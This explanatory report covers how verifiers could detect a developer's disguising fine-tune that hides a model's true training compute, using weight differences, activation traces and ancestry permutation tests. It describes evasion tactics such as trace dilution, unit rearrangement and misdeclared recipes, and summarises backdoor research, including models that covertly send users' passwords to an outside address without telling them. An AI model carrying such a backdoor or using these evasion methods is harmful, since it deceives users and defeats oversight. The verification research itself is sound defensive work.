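# Detecting a fine-tune meant to disguise an AI model's training history

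## What is a disguising fine-tune, and what can a verifier examine?

A disguising fine-tune is a short, undeclared round of extra training that changes a finished AI model so that its measurable properties fit a false account of how its developer trained it. A developer has a motive to do this wherever a rule depends on how much computation went into training. Regulators look at computation because the size of a training run is sometimes a proxy for risk, as Scher and Thiergart note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10^24.

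Suppose a developer gives a verifier, the body that checks compliance, a language model with 70 billion parameters and declares that training took 10^24 operations, when it actually took 10^25. The developer expects the verifier to run tests that estimate how much training the model had. So in the last days before the handover, the developer trains the model a little further on material chosen to make those tests give a result near 10^24. The verifier receives the declared model with the disguise already in it.

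*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) calls this kind of developer a "covert adversary", meaning one that may gain from breaking a rule but will break it only if it can still look compliant. The rest of this report assumes such a developer, because one that did not mind getting caught would not bother with a disguising fine-tune.

### How developers train a model and count the cost

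A model's weights, or parameters, are adjustable numbers arranged in large tables called matrices. To predict the next word of a text, a computer passes the text through these matrices by multiplication and addition. The weights' random starting values are called the random initialization. In pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model in batches. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point during training.

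Fine-tuning is the same process, but it starts from trained weights instead of random ones and is usually far shorter. A full fine-tune can move every weight independently. Many developers prefer a low-rank update, which is cheaper. Suppose a model contains an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, which has about 67 million numbers. The developer keeps the original matrix fixed, trains two thin matrices of 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192, and adds their product to the original. The product is the same size as the original, so every entry can change. But the developer trained only 262,144 numbers, and all the changes lie along 16 directions out of a possible 8,192.

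For the cost, Erben, Negele and colleagues give the usual rule of thumb in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre. Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out the nudges, takes about twice that. The sum is six, so

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters in use for each token and D the number of training tokens. The rule is rough, though not very. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

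Training a 70-billion-parameter model takes 4.2 × 10^11 operations per token. The declared 10^24 operations correspond to about 2.4 trillion tokens, and the true 10^25 to about 24 trillion. Anyone with the weights can count the parameters, so the developer has to lie about the number of tokens.

By the same arithmetic, the disguising fine-tune uses too little compute for a verifier to catch it on that basis. A fine-tune on a billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^20 operations, 1/24,000 of the real run. If it counted as a separate run, it would fall well below the 10^22 operations under which Scher and colleagues would leave training unmonitored. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), another proposal for compute limits, adds the compute used in fine-tuning to that of the original model, which here raises the total by less than 0.01 percent.

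### What the disguise is aimed at

Paperwork is the easiest thing to check. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the 6ND figure with a second estimate from the hardware, found by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the duration, and the share of peak speed achieved. Honest estimates by the two methods can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. But they concede that this comparison cannot expose fraudulent reporting, since both sets of figures come from the developer. A developer could divide both the token count and the chip-hours by ten, and the two estimates would still agree as closely as before.

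The verifier is left with the model itself, and can look for compute signals, which are measurable properties of a finished model that vary with the amount of training it received. The best-known is loss, the average error in predicting text the model has not seen. Perplexity is an equivalent measure, and Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to adopt it as a shared measure for safety standards. Loss falls smoothly as training compute grows, so a regulator could infer compute from performance without access to the developer's secrets, as Erben and colleagues point out.

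A developer could also train a model to reach a chosen perplexity score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call perplexity gameable in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, and remark that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would give almost no probability to any sentence containing the word "zebra", so its perplexity on ordinary text would be very high, but it could still reason about nearly anything. A verifier would soon notice the missing letter. The concern is a fine-tune that worsens the score by the right amount in a less visible way.

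As Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), pretraining loss is a property of the raw pretrained model, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. A verifier who wants to measure it accurately will therefore ask for the raw checkpoint, which is also the one a developer with something to hide would doctor.

### Why finding a fine-tune proves little

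Almost every publicly released model has had further training for legitimate reasons. Developers train raw models into assistants, and other companies then adapt those assistants because, as Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena observe in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), fine-tuning costs little compared with training from scratch. Even a perfect fine-tune detector would therefore flag nearly every model. To accuse a developer of disguise, a verifier has to establish something beyond the presence of a fine-tune, and there are three candidates for what that could be.

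The verifier might show that the fine-tune was undeclared, for example if the developer listed two stages of training but the weights show signs of three. This is a clear breach if the agreement required a full list, but the missing stage may be harmless and left out by mistake.

Or the verifier might show that the fine-tune differs from the one the developer declared. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) formalizes such a check. The client knows the training data, the settings and a cryptographic hash of the starting weights (a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes). The client then verifies that the declared number of training steps from those weights leads to the claimed checkpoint. This gives a strong guarantee about those steps, but none about anything that happened before them. In the case above, the developer can apply the disguise, hash the resulting weights, and then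 run an honest fine-tune that passes the check.

Ideally, the verifier would show that the fine-tune moved a compute signal toward the false declaration. This comes closest to the actual accusation, but it is the hardest to establish because innocent fine-tunes move compute signals too. For example, training a model to hold conversations often makes it worse at predicting ordinary web pages. The verifier therefore needs to measure the signal before and after the fine-tune, and to know roughly how far innocent fine-tunes normally move it.

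### What the verifier holds

How much of this a verifier can establish depends on what it has in hand.

| What the verifier holds | The question open to it |
|---|---|
| The declared model and an earlier checkpoint | What did the later training change, and does that match the declared fine-tune? |
| The declared model and other models | Does the declared model share ancestry with any of them? |
| The declared model alone | Do its weights and behaviour fit the declared amount of training? |
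| The declared model and a training record | Would the declared training have produced these weights? |
| Query access only | Does the model behave more like some other model than chance would explain? |

An earlier checkpoint is the most useful evidence, since the verifier can subtract one set of weights from the other and examine the difference directly. But if the developer chose the checkpoint, the disguise may already be in both copies and will cancel out in the subtraction. Shavit proposes collecting snapshots outside the developer's control, using firmware on AI chips that occasionally saves the weights in the chip's memory for an inspector to retrieve later. A snapshot from shortly before the disguise would let the verifier see what the fine-tune changed.

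A verifier can also compare the declared model with another model whose training history is known. Two checkpoints share ancestry if they inherited weights from the same earlier checkpoint or random initialization. If a model was declared to have been trained from scratch but shares ancestry with a model that took 10^25 operations, that casts doubt on the declaration. The declared amount of training could still be correct, because the two models may have split at 10^23 operations, after which the declared one was trained for only 9 × 10^23 more.

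A verifier that has only the declared model has no baseline from the same training run. It must rely on regularities that hold across models, such as the relation between loss and compute, or look for remnants of the random starting values in the weights. If it also has a training record (the data order, code and intermediate checkpoints), it can run a much more direct test by repeating part of the declared run and comparing the results.

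A verifier who can only query a model has the least to examine, but can still often tell whether it was derived from a suspected parent. Nikolić and colleagues sent random prompts to both models, counted how often they produced the same next token, and compared that rate with the rate for unrelated control models. In benchmarks with more than 600 models, 90–95% of the pairs they flagged were truly parent and child, and they found 80–90% of all such pairs. They left deliberate evasion outside their scope, so these results don't show how well the method works against a disguising fine-tune.

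A verifier can also combine positions, as Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues do in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) by pairing a training record with queries. A language model memorizes recent training examples better than older ones, so it tends to assign higher probabilities to examples that came later in training, and some of this pattern survives fine-tuning. In all but six of more than 40 fine-tunes of openly documented models, the correlation between probability and training order was so strong that chance would produce it less than about once in a hundred million times. The test needs the true order of the training data, which a developer disguising a model's history has a strong reason to withhold.

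### How to read a p-value

An example shows precisely what "too strong for chance" means. A verifier has an older model that took 10^25 operations to train and wants to know whether the declared model is related to it. The verifier computes a similarity score of 0.31 between the two models' weights, and must then decide whether that score is higher than chance would explain.

The verifier needs to know what scores unrelated models would produce. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) obtain these scores without training any new models. Each layer of a model contains thousands of hidden units, small intermediate calculations whose order is arbitrary. The verifier makes 99 copies of the older model, shuffles the hidden units in each, and scores every copy against the declared model. The 99 scores, which might all fall between −0.02 and 0.02, form the null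 distribution, the scores to expect if the two models are unrelated.

The null hypothesis is that the two models began from separate random initializations. If it holds, and the older model's training treated all hidden units alike, the original order is no more likely to score highest than any shuffled order, so the real score has one chance in 100 of ranking first. It did rank first, so the p-value is 1/100, or 0.01. If four shuffled copies had scored higher, it would have been 5/100, or 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a score at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true, not the probability that the developer is innocent.

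A verifier who raises an alarm at p-values of 0.01 or less should expect about ten false positives in every thousand comparisons of unrelated models. With 99 shuffled copies, the verifier cannot set a stricter threshold, because the lowest possible p-value is 1/100. Zhu and colleagues ran into this limit and avoided it by using scores whose null distribution is known mathematically, which can give far smaller p-values without extra shuffling.

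The conclusion a test supports depends on which null hypothesis it rejects. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) also builds a null distribution by shuffling, but it shuffles scores among candidate models and rejects the hypothesis that all candidates are equally close to the suspect. Neither null hypothesis is about honesty. A p-value of 10^-300 against separate initializations is overwhelming evidence of shared ancestry but no evidence of disguise, since an honest fine-tune would give the same result. A test for disguise needs a null distribution from honestly fine-tuned models, which someone has to collect or train because shuffling cannot produce them.

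### Rearranged weights and fresh copies

Two other manoeuvres resemble a disguising fine-tune and call for different tests. One is the function-preserving rearrangement. Because the order of hidden units is arbitrary, a developer can reorder them, move their incoming and outgoing weights to match, and get a model with identical outputs. Subtracting the earlier checkpoint then gives a huge but meaningless difference, and Zhu and colleagues note that the shuffling test above is unlikely to flag a fine-tuned model if someone reorders its units afterwards. But no training took place and the loss is unchanged, so a rearrangement hides the model's ancestry without making a 10^25 model predict text like a 10^24 one. Some compute signals read from the weights are more vulnerable, because a developer can double one matrix and halve the next, which changes the size of the weights but not the outputs.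 A careful cheat would fine-tune the model first and rearrange it afterwards.

The other manoeuvre is distillation, in which the developer trains a new model, from a new random initialization, on the outputs of an existing one. For example, the developer could keep the 10^25-operation model private and use it as the teacher for a new 70-billion-parameter student trained with 10^24 operations. Zhu and colleagues define teacher and student as independent, so a test of shared ancestry should correctly find none.

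Whether the declaration of 10^24 is then a lie depends on the counting rule. *Keep the Future Human* includes the teacher's training in the student's total, which makes it 1.1 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the compute used to run a frozen teacher. If the teacher processes each of the 2.4 trillion training tokens once, at two operations per parameter, that adds about 3.4 × 10^23, for a total near 1.3 × 10^24. The developer has understated the figure under either rule, though by very different amounts, and there is no fine-tune for the verifier to find.

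## What does the difference between two checkpoints reveal?

Suppose the verifier holds an earlier checkpoint of the 70-billion-parameter model, perhaps a snapshot that a chip saved outside the developer's control, as Shavit proposes. Let W be one matrix from that checkpoint and W′ the same matrix in the declared model. The weight difference, D = W′ − W, is the net change that training made to the matrix between the two saves. D is easy to compute, but it is hard to know what it would look like if the developer had not disguised the model's training history.

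### Size, sparsity and directions

The size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For each layer, a verifier would divide the size of D by the size of W. If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with entries typically around 0.02, its size is about 82, so a D of size 0.41 is a change of 0.5%. Sparsity is the share of entries that did not change at all.

Neither number shows whether the changes have a pattern. For that the verifier uses the singular value decomposition, which writes D as a sum of simple pieces:

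D = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece has an input direction v, an output direction u and a singular value σ. A layer of the model receives a list of numbers called an activation. The first piece adds u₁ to the layer's output in proportion to σ₁ and to how far the activation points along v₁. The pieces are ordered from the largest σ to the smallest, and the list of σ's is called the spectrum. The squared singular values add up to the squared size of D, so we can say, for example, that the first 16 pieces hold 20% of the change.

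If the difference matrix D is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries and 4,096 singular values. After a full fine-tune, the singular values normally tail off gradually. A rank-16 update is built from only 131,072 trained numbers, 0.8% of the number of entries in D. At most 16 of its singular values are nonzero, so the spectrum drops abruptly to zero.

In practice, the singular values of D drop steeply after the update's rank but don't reach exactly zero. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps two to three significant digits, so adding the update to W and saving the result leaves a small rounding error in nearly every entry. In the example above, these errors alone would give D thousands of singular values of up to about 0.005. A rank-16 update of size 0.41 has singular values around 0.1, twenty times higher, so the drop is still easy to see. But a verifier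 who counted all the non-zero values would wrongly conclude that the update had full rank.

### What ordinary training leaves behind

A steep drop after the first 16 singular values of the weight difference reveals a low-rank fine-tune. Many honest developers use LoRA, the standard low-rank method, so the drop is evidence of disguise only if the developer declared a full fine-tune or no fine-tune.

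Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found another mark of low-rank training by decomposing W and W′ separately. They compared each of the ten strongest directions of W′ with the directions of W, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They called a direction an intruder dimension if even its closest match in W fell below a chosen threshold. In Llama 2 7B models fine-tuned on code or mathematics, LoRA left intruder dimensions at ranks up to at least 256. Full fine-tunes almost never had any, even at lenient thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9, and nor did a LoRA update of rank 2,048. Full fine-tuning mostly makes small adjustments to existing directions.

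A developer hiding compute would want to raise the model's loss on ordinary text, and a LoRA fine-tune can do this through a handful of intruder dimensions. When Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the singular values of these dimensions after training, the models predicted pretraining text much better and lost little performance on the new task. But honest LoRA fine-tunes raise the loss in the same way, so a verifier can't identify a disguise from this alone.

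The difference between two checkpoints depends on the kind of training as well as the method. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after each stage. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning. Although the reinforcement learning updates were sparse, their average rank was over 99% of the maximum, meaning they changed the weight matrices along nearly all directions. Similarly, changing every diagonal entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix alters only 0.02% of its entries but can produce an update of full rank. A LoRA update, by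 contrast, changes nearly every entry but only along a few directions.

The pattern of which weights changed between two checkpoints is less useful as a fingerprint than it looks, because much of it comes from rounding. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step. But bfloat16, a 16-bit format, cannot register a change much smaller than 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02 that is about 0.00008, while a typical step in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003. The training program accumulates these steps in a 32-bit copy, but the weight would need about 26 steps in the same direction before its 16-bit value changed.

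Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, objected that Mukherjee's team had treated any two weights within 0.00001 of each other as equal, although the spacing of bfloat16 numbers depends on their magnitude. They repeated the count with a tolerance proportional to each weight. The gap between the two kinds of training survived, but reinforcement learning looked less sparse than before:

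| Starting model | Further training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Supervised, mathematics and code | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Supervised, mathematics | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reinforcement learning, mixed tasks | 36–38% |

Most of the sparsity disappeared when the same team raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. A developer chooses the learning rate and the storage format, so a verifier should not treat sparsity as proof of any particular kind of training. Mukherjee and colleagues also saw sparse updates in supervised training when the examples were the model's own best answers.

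The location of the changes is harder to explain away. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from one model but used different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights that both had changed by the number that either had changed. In the layer they report, the ratio was 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. According to *Sparsity Curse* (2026), separate supervised fine-tunes of one model tend to move along shared principal directions, but separate reinforcement learning runs do not. A verifier would therefore do better to compare which weights changed when checking a declared reinforcement learning stage, and the leading directions of change when checking a supervised one.

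### Reading what a fine-tune taught

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) went further and asked what the largest pieces of D do. *Watch the Weights* describes their method, WeightWatch, which has three steps.

1. In each layer, take the two matrices whose output goes directly into the model's running state (the last matrix of the attention block and the last of the feed-forward block). Decompose D for each and keep the 20 output directions with the largest singular values. A 32-layer model gives 1,280 directions.
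2. Run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model. At every token, compute the cosine similarity between the activation and each direction, and record the lowest and highest values seen.
3. Flag any later input that falls outside the recorded range for some direction, then widen the range to include it.

The chance that an ordinary conversation raises a false alarm is at most about 2t/n, where t is the number of directions and n is the number of ordinary conversations so far, including the latest. The latest conversation is no more likely than any other to hold the record high for a given direction, so it sets a new high with probability 1/n, and a new low with the same probability. For 1,280 directions and a million conversations, the bound is about 0.26%.

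The main test used models with backdoors, which made them comply with harmful requests only when the prompt contained a secret trigger. In eight of nine set-ups, covering LoRA, full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, WeightWatch flagged 93% to 100% of the triggered responses, with false alarms below 1%. In the ninth, a LoRA model, it flagged 67%. That model's trigger included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in ordinary conversations, and detection was much better when Zhong and Raghunathan repeated the run with other trigger words.

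The researchers also tested unlearning, which is fine-tuning a model to lose particular knowledge. This is closer to a disguise because the aim is to make the model look less capable. WeightWatch flagged 91% of responses about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books and 95% of harmful requests in a model trained to block them. It flagged only 36% in a third model, which had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity. This model still had some of the knowledge, though. The researchers recovered 77% of its original score on the biology test and 39% on the cybersecurity test by removing the flagged directions, which they had found from the weight difference, from its activations.

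Finally, they examined three public assistants, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each, collected the ones that scored highest and lowest on each direction, and had GPT-5.1 summarize what those had in common. Qwen had 26 directions about emoji, compared with one in OLMo and two in Llama. On 50 suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in half of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. Llama had the most directions about mathematics. All three had a few about writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, and nobody seems to have documented this before.

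OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so it can be used to check how complete such a list is. Midjourney prompts made up only about 0.1% of the sampled data but produced three directions, while political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% and produced none. Zhong and Raghunathan give the plausible explanation that data can be present without changing the model's behaviour much. A verifier can therefore use WeightWatch to find training material that the developer left off the list, but finding none does not show that the list is complete.

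This method would probably work badly on a disguise that makes the model slightly worse at predicting all ordinary text. The disguise's activations would count as normal because they would appear in every conversation used to set the normal ranges. A disguise that acts only on the passages in the verifier's test is much more like a backdoor. To detect one, the verifier could set the ranges on ordinary text and then check whether the test passages raise an alarm.

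### Traces in activations, and how to dilute them

A verifier with both checkpoints can also run the same text through each and subtract the activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this with 10,000 random web passages in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. At a layer halfway through the model, they averaged the difference over the passages for each of the first five tokens. They then translated each average into the words it most resembles. They also added a scaled-up copy of the average to the activations while the model wrote, which pushed the text toward the subject of the fine-tune. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", and with the copy added, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a cake recipe.

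The team gave these results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it what each of 33 fine-tunes was about. It identified the broad objective for 91% of them, while an agent that could only chat with the two models identified 39%, even with 50 attempts. The GPT-5 agent did about as well when the team compared the narrowly fine-tuned assistant with the raw pretrained model, so that the difference also included all the ordinary assistant training. This matters when the comparison is with an older snapshot.

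Each of these fine-tunes was narrow, meaning that all its examples were about the same subject. Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting, in which a model trained only on examples about cakes lowers its loss by leaning toward cakes all the time. To test this, they mixed ordinary web text into 40,000 narrow examples. Adding one ordinary passage for every ten narrow examples weakened the trace considerably. At one for one, the agents' average grade fell below the level that counted as identifying the broad subject. With the added text, the models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Broad assistant training left little or no trace.

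This makes a disguise harder for a verifier to detect. A developer trying to shift the loss on ordinary text would train on ordinary text anyway, so the dilution would take no extra effort, and the fine-tune may have no particular subject for an agent to identify.

### Checking a change against its description

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gave the task a form much closer to treaty verification. In Bulut's scenario, a team receives a fine-tuned model and a brief that, like a treaty declaration, describes in a few sentences what the fine-tune should change. The team must determine whether the fine-tune changed anything else that matters for security.

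A script decomposes D for the matrices that write into the model's running state and lists the vocabulary words closest to the main output directions. It also feeds single words to the last feed-forward block before and after the fine-tune, and lists the words whose scores rose most. Clean fine-tunes of the same model show which changes are routine. The results fit on one page, which GPT-6 Astra reads alongside the brief and six example tasks. In the main experiment, the backdoor made the model write code that sent its web requests to addresses ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". On a typical page, one row showed that the fine-tune raised the score of "invalid" where the model was about to write "test", a change found in none of 22 clean fine-tunes.

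Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes of a 270-million-parameter model and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the brief allowed the redirect, it flagged only one of the 47. So its verdict depended on whether the change matched the brief, which is what a verifier needs to know, and not merely on whether the model had changed.

The weaknesses are serious, though. Astra detected none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, none of 12 backdoors that changed a single character in the address, and only two of 16 harmful fine-tunes of kinds that another language model had proposed. Bulut could not show that Astra did better than a simple script reading the same page. In the median layer of three models, the top 16 directions accounted for only 15% to 19% of the squared size of D for the feed-forward output matrix. Bulut also did not test an attacker who knew the method.

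It worked better to run both models on the six example tasks and list the words that became more likely. Given this list, Astra flagged 46 of the 47 full fine-tunes and 41 of the 48 adapters. A verifier who has both sets of weights therefore has good reason to run the models as well as subtract the weights.

The vocabulary page is the wrong summary for detecting a disguise because it lists words and, by design, omits the size of the change. A fine-tune that made the model slightly less certain about everything might not cause any particular word to be listed.

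### The honest twin

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful experimental design for this purpose, but it measures only how far the weights moved. The researchers built backdoored versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B that could run commands on a user's computer. When the date in their instructions reached 2026, the models sent the user's passwords and keys to an outside address while doing the requested work, without mentioning it in their replies. The researchers also trained a benign twin of each model with the same recipe and the same data, minus the poisoned half.

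They measured drift with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap, at any value x, between the share of weights below x in the original model and the share below x in the fine-tuned one. They computed it for each matrix from a random sample of 100,000 entries and kept the highest result for each model.

| Model | Benign twin | Backdoored model | Ratio | Ratio at equal training steps |
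|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 | 1.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 | 1.25 |

Each model's drift has to be compared with its twin's because the honest 8B model drifted about four times as far as the backdoored 4B model. Any single threshold that flagged the backdoored 4B model would also flag the honest 8B one. The backdoored models had twice as much data and so took about twice as many training steps, which might have explained their extra drift. The last column therefore compares checkpoints at equal steps, where the gap is smaller but still present.

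Still, a ratio of 1.25 is weak evidence. It falls below the cut-off of 1.3 that Pallakonda and colleagues suggest for their own data, and they trained only one benign twin of each size, so nobody knows how much two benign twins would differ. A similar comparison of activations gave ratios of 1.04 and 1.20. The audit also requires the suspect model's true training recipe. A developer trying to disguise a model would probably misstate the recipe, and the team did not test what happens in that case.

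The statistic also misses changes that only rearrange the weights, because it compares their overall distribution. If training changed three weights from 1, 2 and 3 to 3, 1 and 2, the statistic would be zero even though every weight had changed. A verifier who can subtract the checkpoints entry by entry has no reason to rely on the statistic alone.

### From new behaviour to a shifted measurement

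Nearly all these studies test for something a model has learned to do. A disguise need not teach the model anything, because it is meant to change a compute signal such as loss. Detection rates for backdoors are therefore weak evidence of how often a verifier would catch a disguise. The benign twin is still useful, as is the idea of judging a change against its description.

If the earlier checkpoint comes from late in the real run, the verifier can begin by measuring the compute signal in both checkpoints, without decomposing anything. Suppose the earlier one looks like a model trained with 10^25 operations and the declared one like a model trained with 10^24. Further training does not normally lower the compute signal, so the developer needs to explain the drop. The obvious explanation is an honest fine-tune, such as conversation training.

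The verifier can test that explanation by running the declared fine-tune itself. It starts from the earlier checkpoint, follows the declared recipe many times with different random seeds, and records the weight difference and the change in loss each time. Suppose the reruns change the weights by 0.4% to 0.5% and raise the loss by 0.01 to 0.02, while the declared model shows a weight change of 0.7% and a loss increase of 0.08. Then the declared fine-tune does not account for the changes in the declared model. If the declared model's loss rose more than it did in any of 99 reruns, the p-value is 0.01, by the same reasoning as in the shuffling test. Unlike in that test, the null hypothesis here is the one the verifier cares about, that the developer did only what it declared.

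Rerunning a short fine-tune many times takes a manageable amount of compute. For a fine-tune on a billion tokens, 99 reruns take about 4.2 × 10^22 operations, or 0.4% of the real training run. A long reinforcement learning stage would take far more compute to repeat, and the verifier might have to settle for a few reruns and a weaker conclusion.

Decomposing D could then help show which part of the change moved the signal. The verifier would remove the leading pieces of D from the declared model one at a time and measure the loss after each removal. If removing a few directions that never appear in the honest reruns brought the loss back down, that would link the undeclared part of the change to the false reading. The experiments on intruder dimensions and unlearning suggest that this can work when the effect comes from a few directions. None of those experiments tested it on a disguise,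 and an effect spread over thousands of directions would be much harder to isolate.

A developer can defeat the reruns by declaring the disguising data as part of an ordinary fine-tune, because the reruns would then reproduce both the weight difference and the rise in loss. But the verifier would still have the measurement from the earlier checkpoint, along with evidence that the declared fine-tune reliably makes a model look less trained.

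An early snapshot is much less useful. If the chip saved the weights after 5 × 10^23 operations, the difference D between the checkpoints contains the remaining 95% of the real training as well as the disguise. The snapshot's loss is then consistent with the false declaration, and testing that declaration would require repeating the second half of a 10^24-operation run.

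## How can a statistical test show that two models share ancestry?

A verifier may have no useful earlier checkpoint of the 70-billion-parameter model but may have another model whose training took 10^25 operations. If the declared model descends from that one, the developer's claim to have trained it from scratch with 10^24 operations is false, even if its loss is consistent with the claim. A disguising fine-tune is meant to change the signals of training compute, but the evidence of ancestry is in the order of the model's hidden units, which is arbitrary and has no effect on the loss.

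### Independence as a hypothesis

Zhu and colleagues, whose shuffling test served above as the example of a p-value, write θ⁰ for a model's random initialization and A for everything else that goes into training it: the data, the order of the data, the learning rate and any random choices along the way. The finished weights are θ = A(θ⁰). For two models, the null hypothesis is

H₀: θ₁ and θ₂ are statistically independent

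This holds whenever the two initializations are independent, even if A is identical for both. Two companies can train on the same text in the same order with the same code, and their models still count as independent.

By the same logic, two models of the same shape that start from the same random seed count as related, even if neither inherited any training from the other. Zhang and Goldstein (2025) adopt this convention for their weight test in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*. A developer who uses the same seed for every run could therefore get a positive result for two models that were trained separately.

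### Why a shuffled model is as likely as the real one

In a Llama model's feed-forward block, hidden unit 7 corresponds to row 7 of the gate and up matrices, which lead into the hidden units, and to column 7 of the down matrix, which leads out of them. To reorder the units, a verifier moves these rows and columns together.

The random initialization treats the units alike. If a block has five units and their starting values come out in the order a, b, c, d, e, then the order c, a, e, b, d was exactly as probable. Training also treats them alike, because the adjustment to a unit's weights depends on the current weights and the data but not on the unit's position. This is true of the standard training algorithms, including stochastic gradient descent and Adam. Shuffling the starting values and then training therefore gives the same model as training first and shuffling afterwards:

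π(A(θ⁰)) = A(π(θ⁰))

where π is any reordering of the units. So a verifier who shuffles a finished model gets exactly the model that the developer would have got from a different, equally probable draw of starting values. Repeating the real training run would take 10^25 operations, and shuffling takes almost none.

The argument would fail if a training program set each unit's learning rate by its position, but developers have no reason to do this. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, satisfies only a weaker version of the condition, but Zhu and colleagues prove that this is enough. Few developers of language models still use dropout.

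These conditions apply only to the model that the verifier shuffles. If that is a reference model with an ordinary training history, the p-value is valid no matter how the developer made the declared model, which limits the risk of wrongly flagging an honest developer. A developer can still hide a relationship by reordering the declared model's units. Zhu and colleagues have a second version of the test for that case, but it lacks the exact guarantee.

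### The permutation test

The shuffling test described earlier works with any measure of similarity. One option is the negative of the distance between the two models' weights, summed over all the matrices, so that a higher score means more similar models. If k of the 99 shuffled copies score higher than the original, the p-value is (k + 1)/100, so it cannot fall below 0.01, even if the two models are identical. To reach a p-value of one in a million, the verifier would need 999,999 copies and would have to compare billions of weights for each.

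Comparing with shuffled copies also makes distance a more useful measure. Earlier researchers had rejected distance because related models are sometimes further apart than unrelated ones. Suppose a heavily fine-tuned relative lies at a distance of 60 from the reference model, and an unrelated model with small weights lies at 50. Judged by distance alone, the unrelated model would seem more closely related. But if the shuffled copies lie at about 80 from the relative and about 50 from the unrelated model, only the relative is unusually close to the reference model. Zhu and colleagues suspect that something like this explains why distance worked in their test.

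Unrelated models can also be similar because ordinary training gives certain products of their weight matrices a common component, as Thakur and Khoury (2026) found in *Training Leaves Traces*. They remove this component and compare what remains, using scores from independent checkpoints as the null distribution. In their benchmarks, the resulting scores perfectly separated descendants from both independent and distilled models.

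### Matching rows instead of making copies

Zhu and colleagues avoid making copies by using a score whose null distribution they can work out in advance. They take the up matrix of one layer from each model and compute the cosine similarity between every row of one and every row of the other. They then pair off the rows, one to one, so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Here is a toy layer with five hidden units:

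| | Declared 1 | Declared 2 | Declared 3 | Declared 4 | Declared 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference 1 | **0.91** | 0.05 | −0.12 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Reference 2 | 0.10 | **0.88** | 0.07 | −0.04 | 0.15 |
| Reference 3 | −0.06 | 0.12 | 0.31 | **0.42** | 0.09 |
| Reference 4 | 0.14 | −0.09 | **0.47** | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Reference 5 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.05 | −0.11 | **0.93** |

The best pairing, in bold, has a total similarity of 3.61. Pairing every unit with the one in the same position would give only 3.38. Read from top to bottom, the matches are 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, which is nearly the original order. Spearman's rank correlation measures how near:

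r = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

where h is the number of units and d is the difference between a unit's position and that of its match. The differences here are 0, 0, 1, −1 and 0, so r = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

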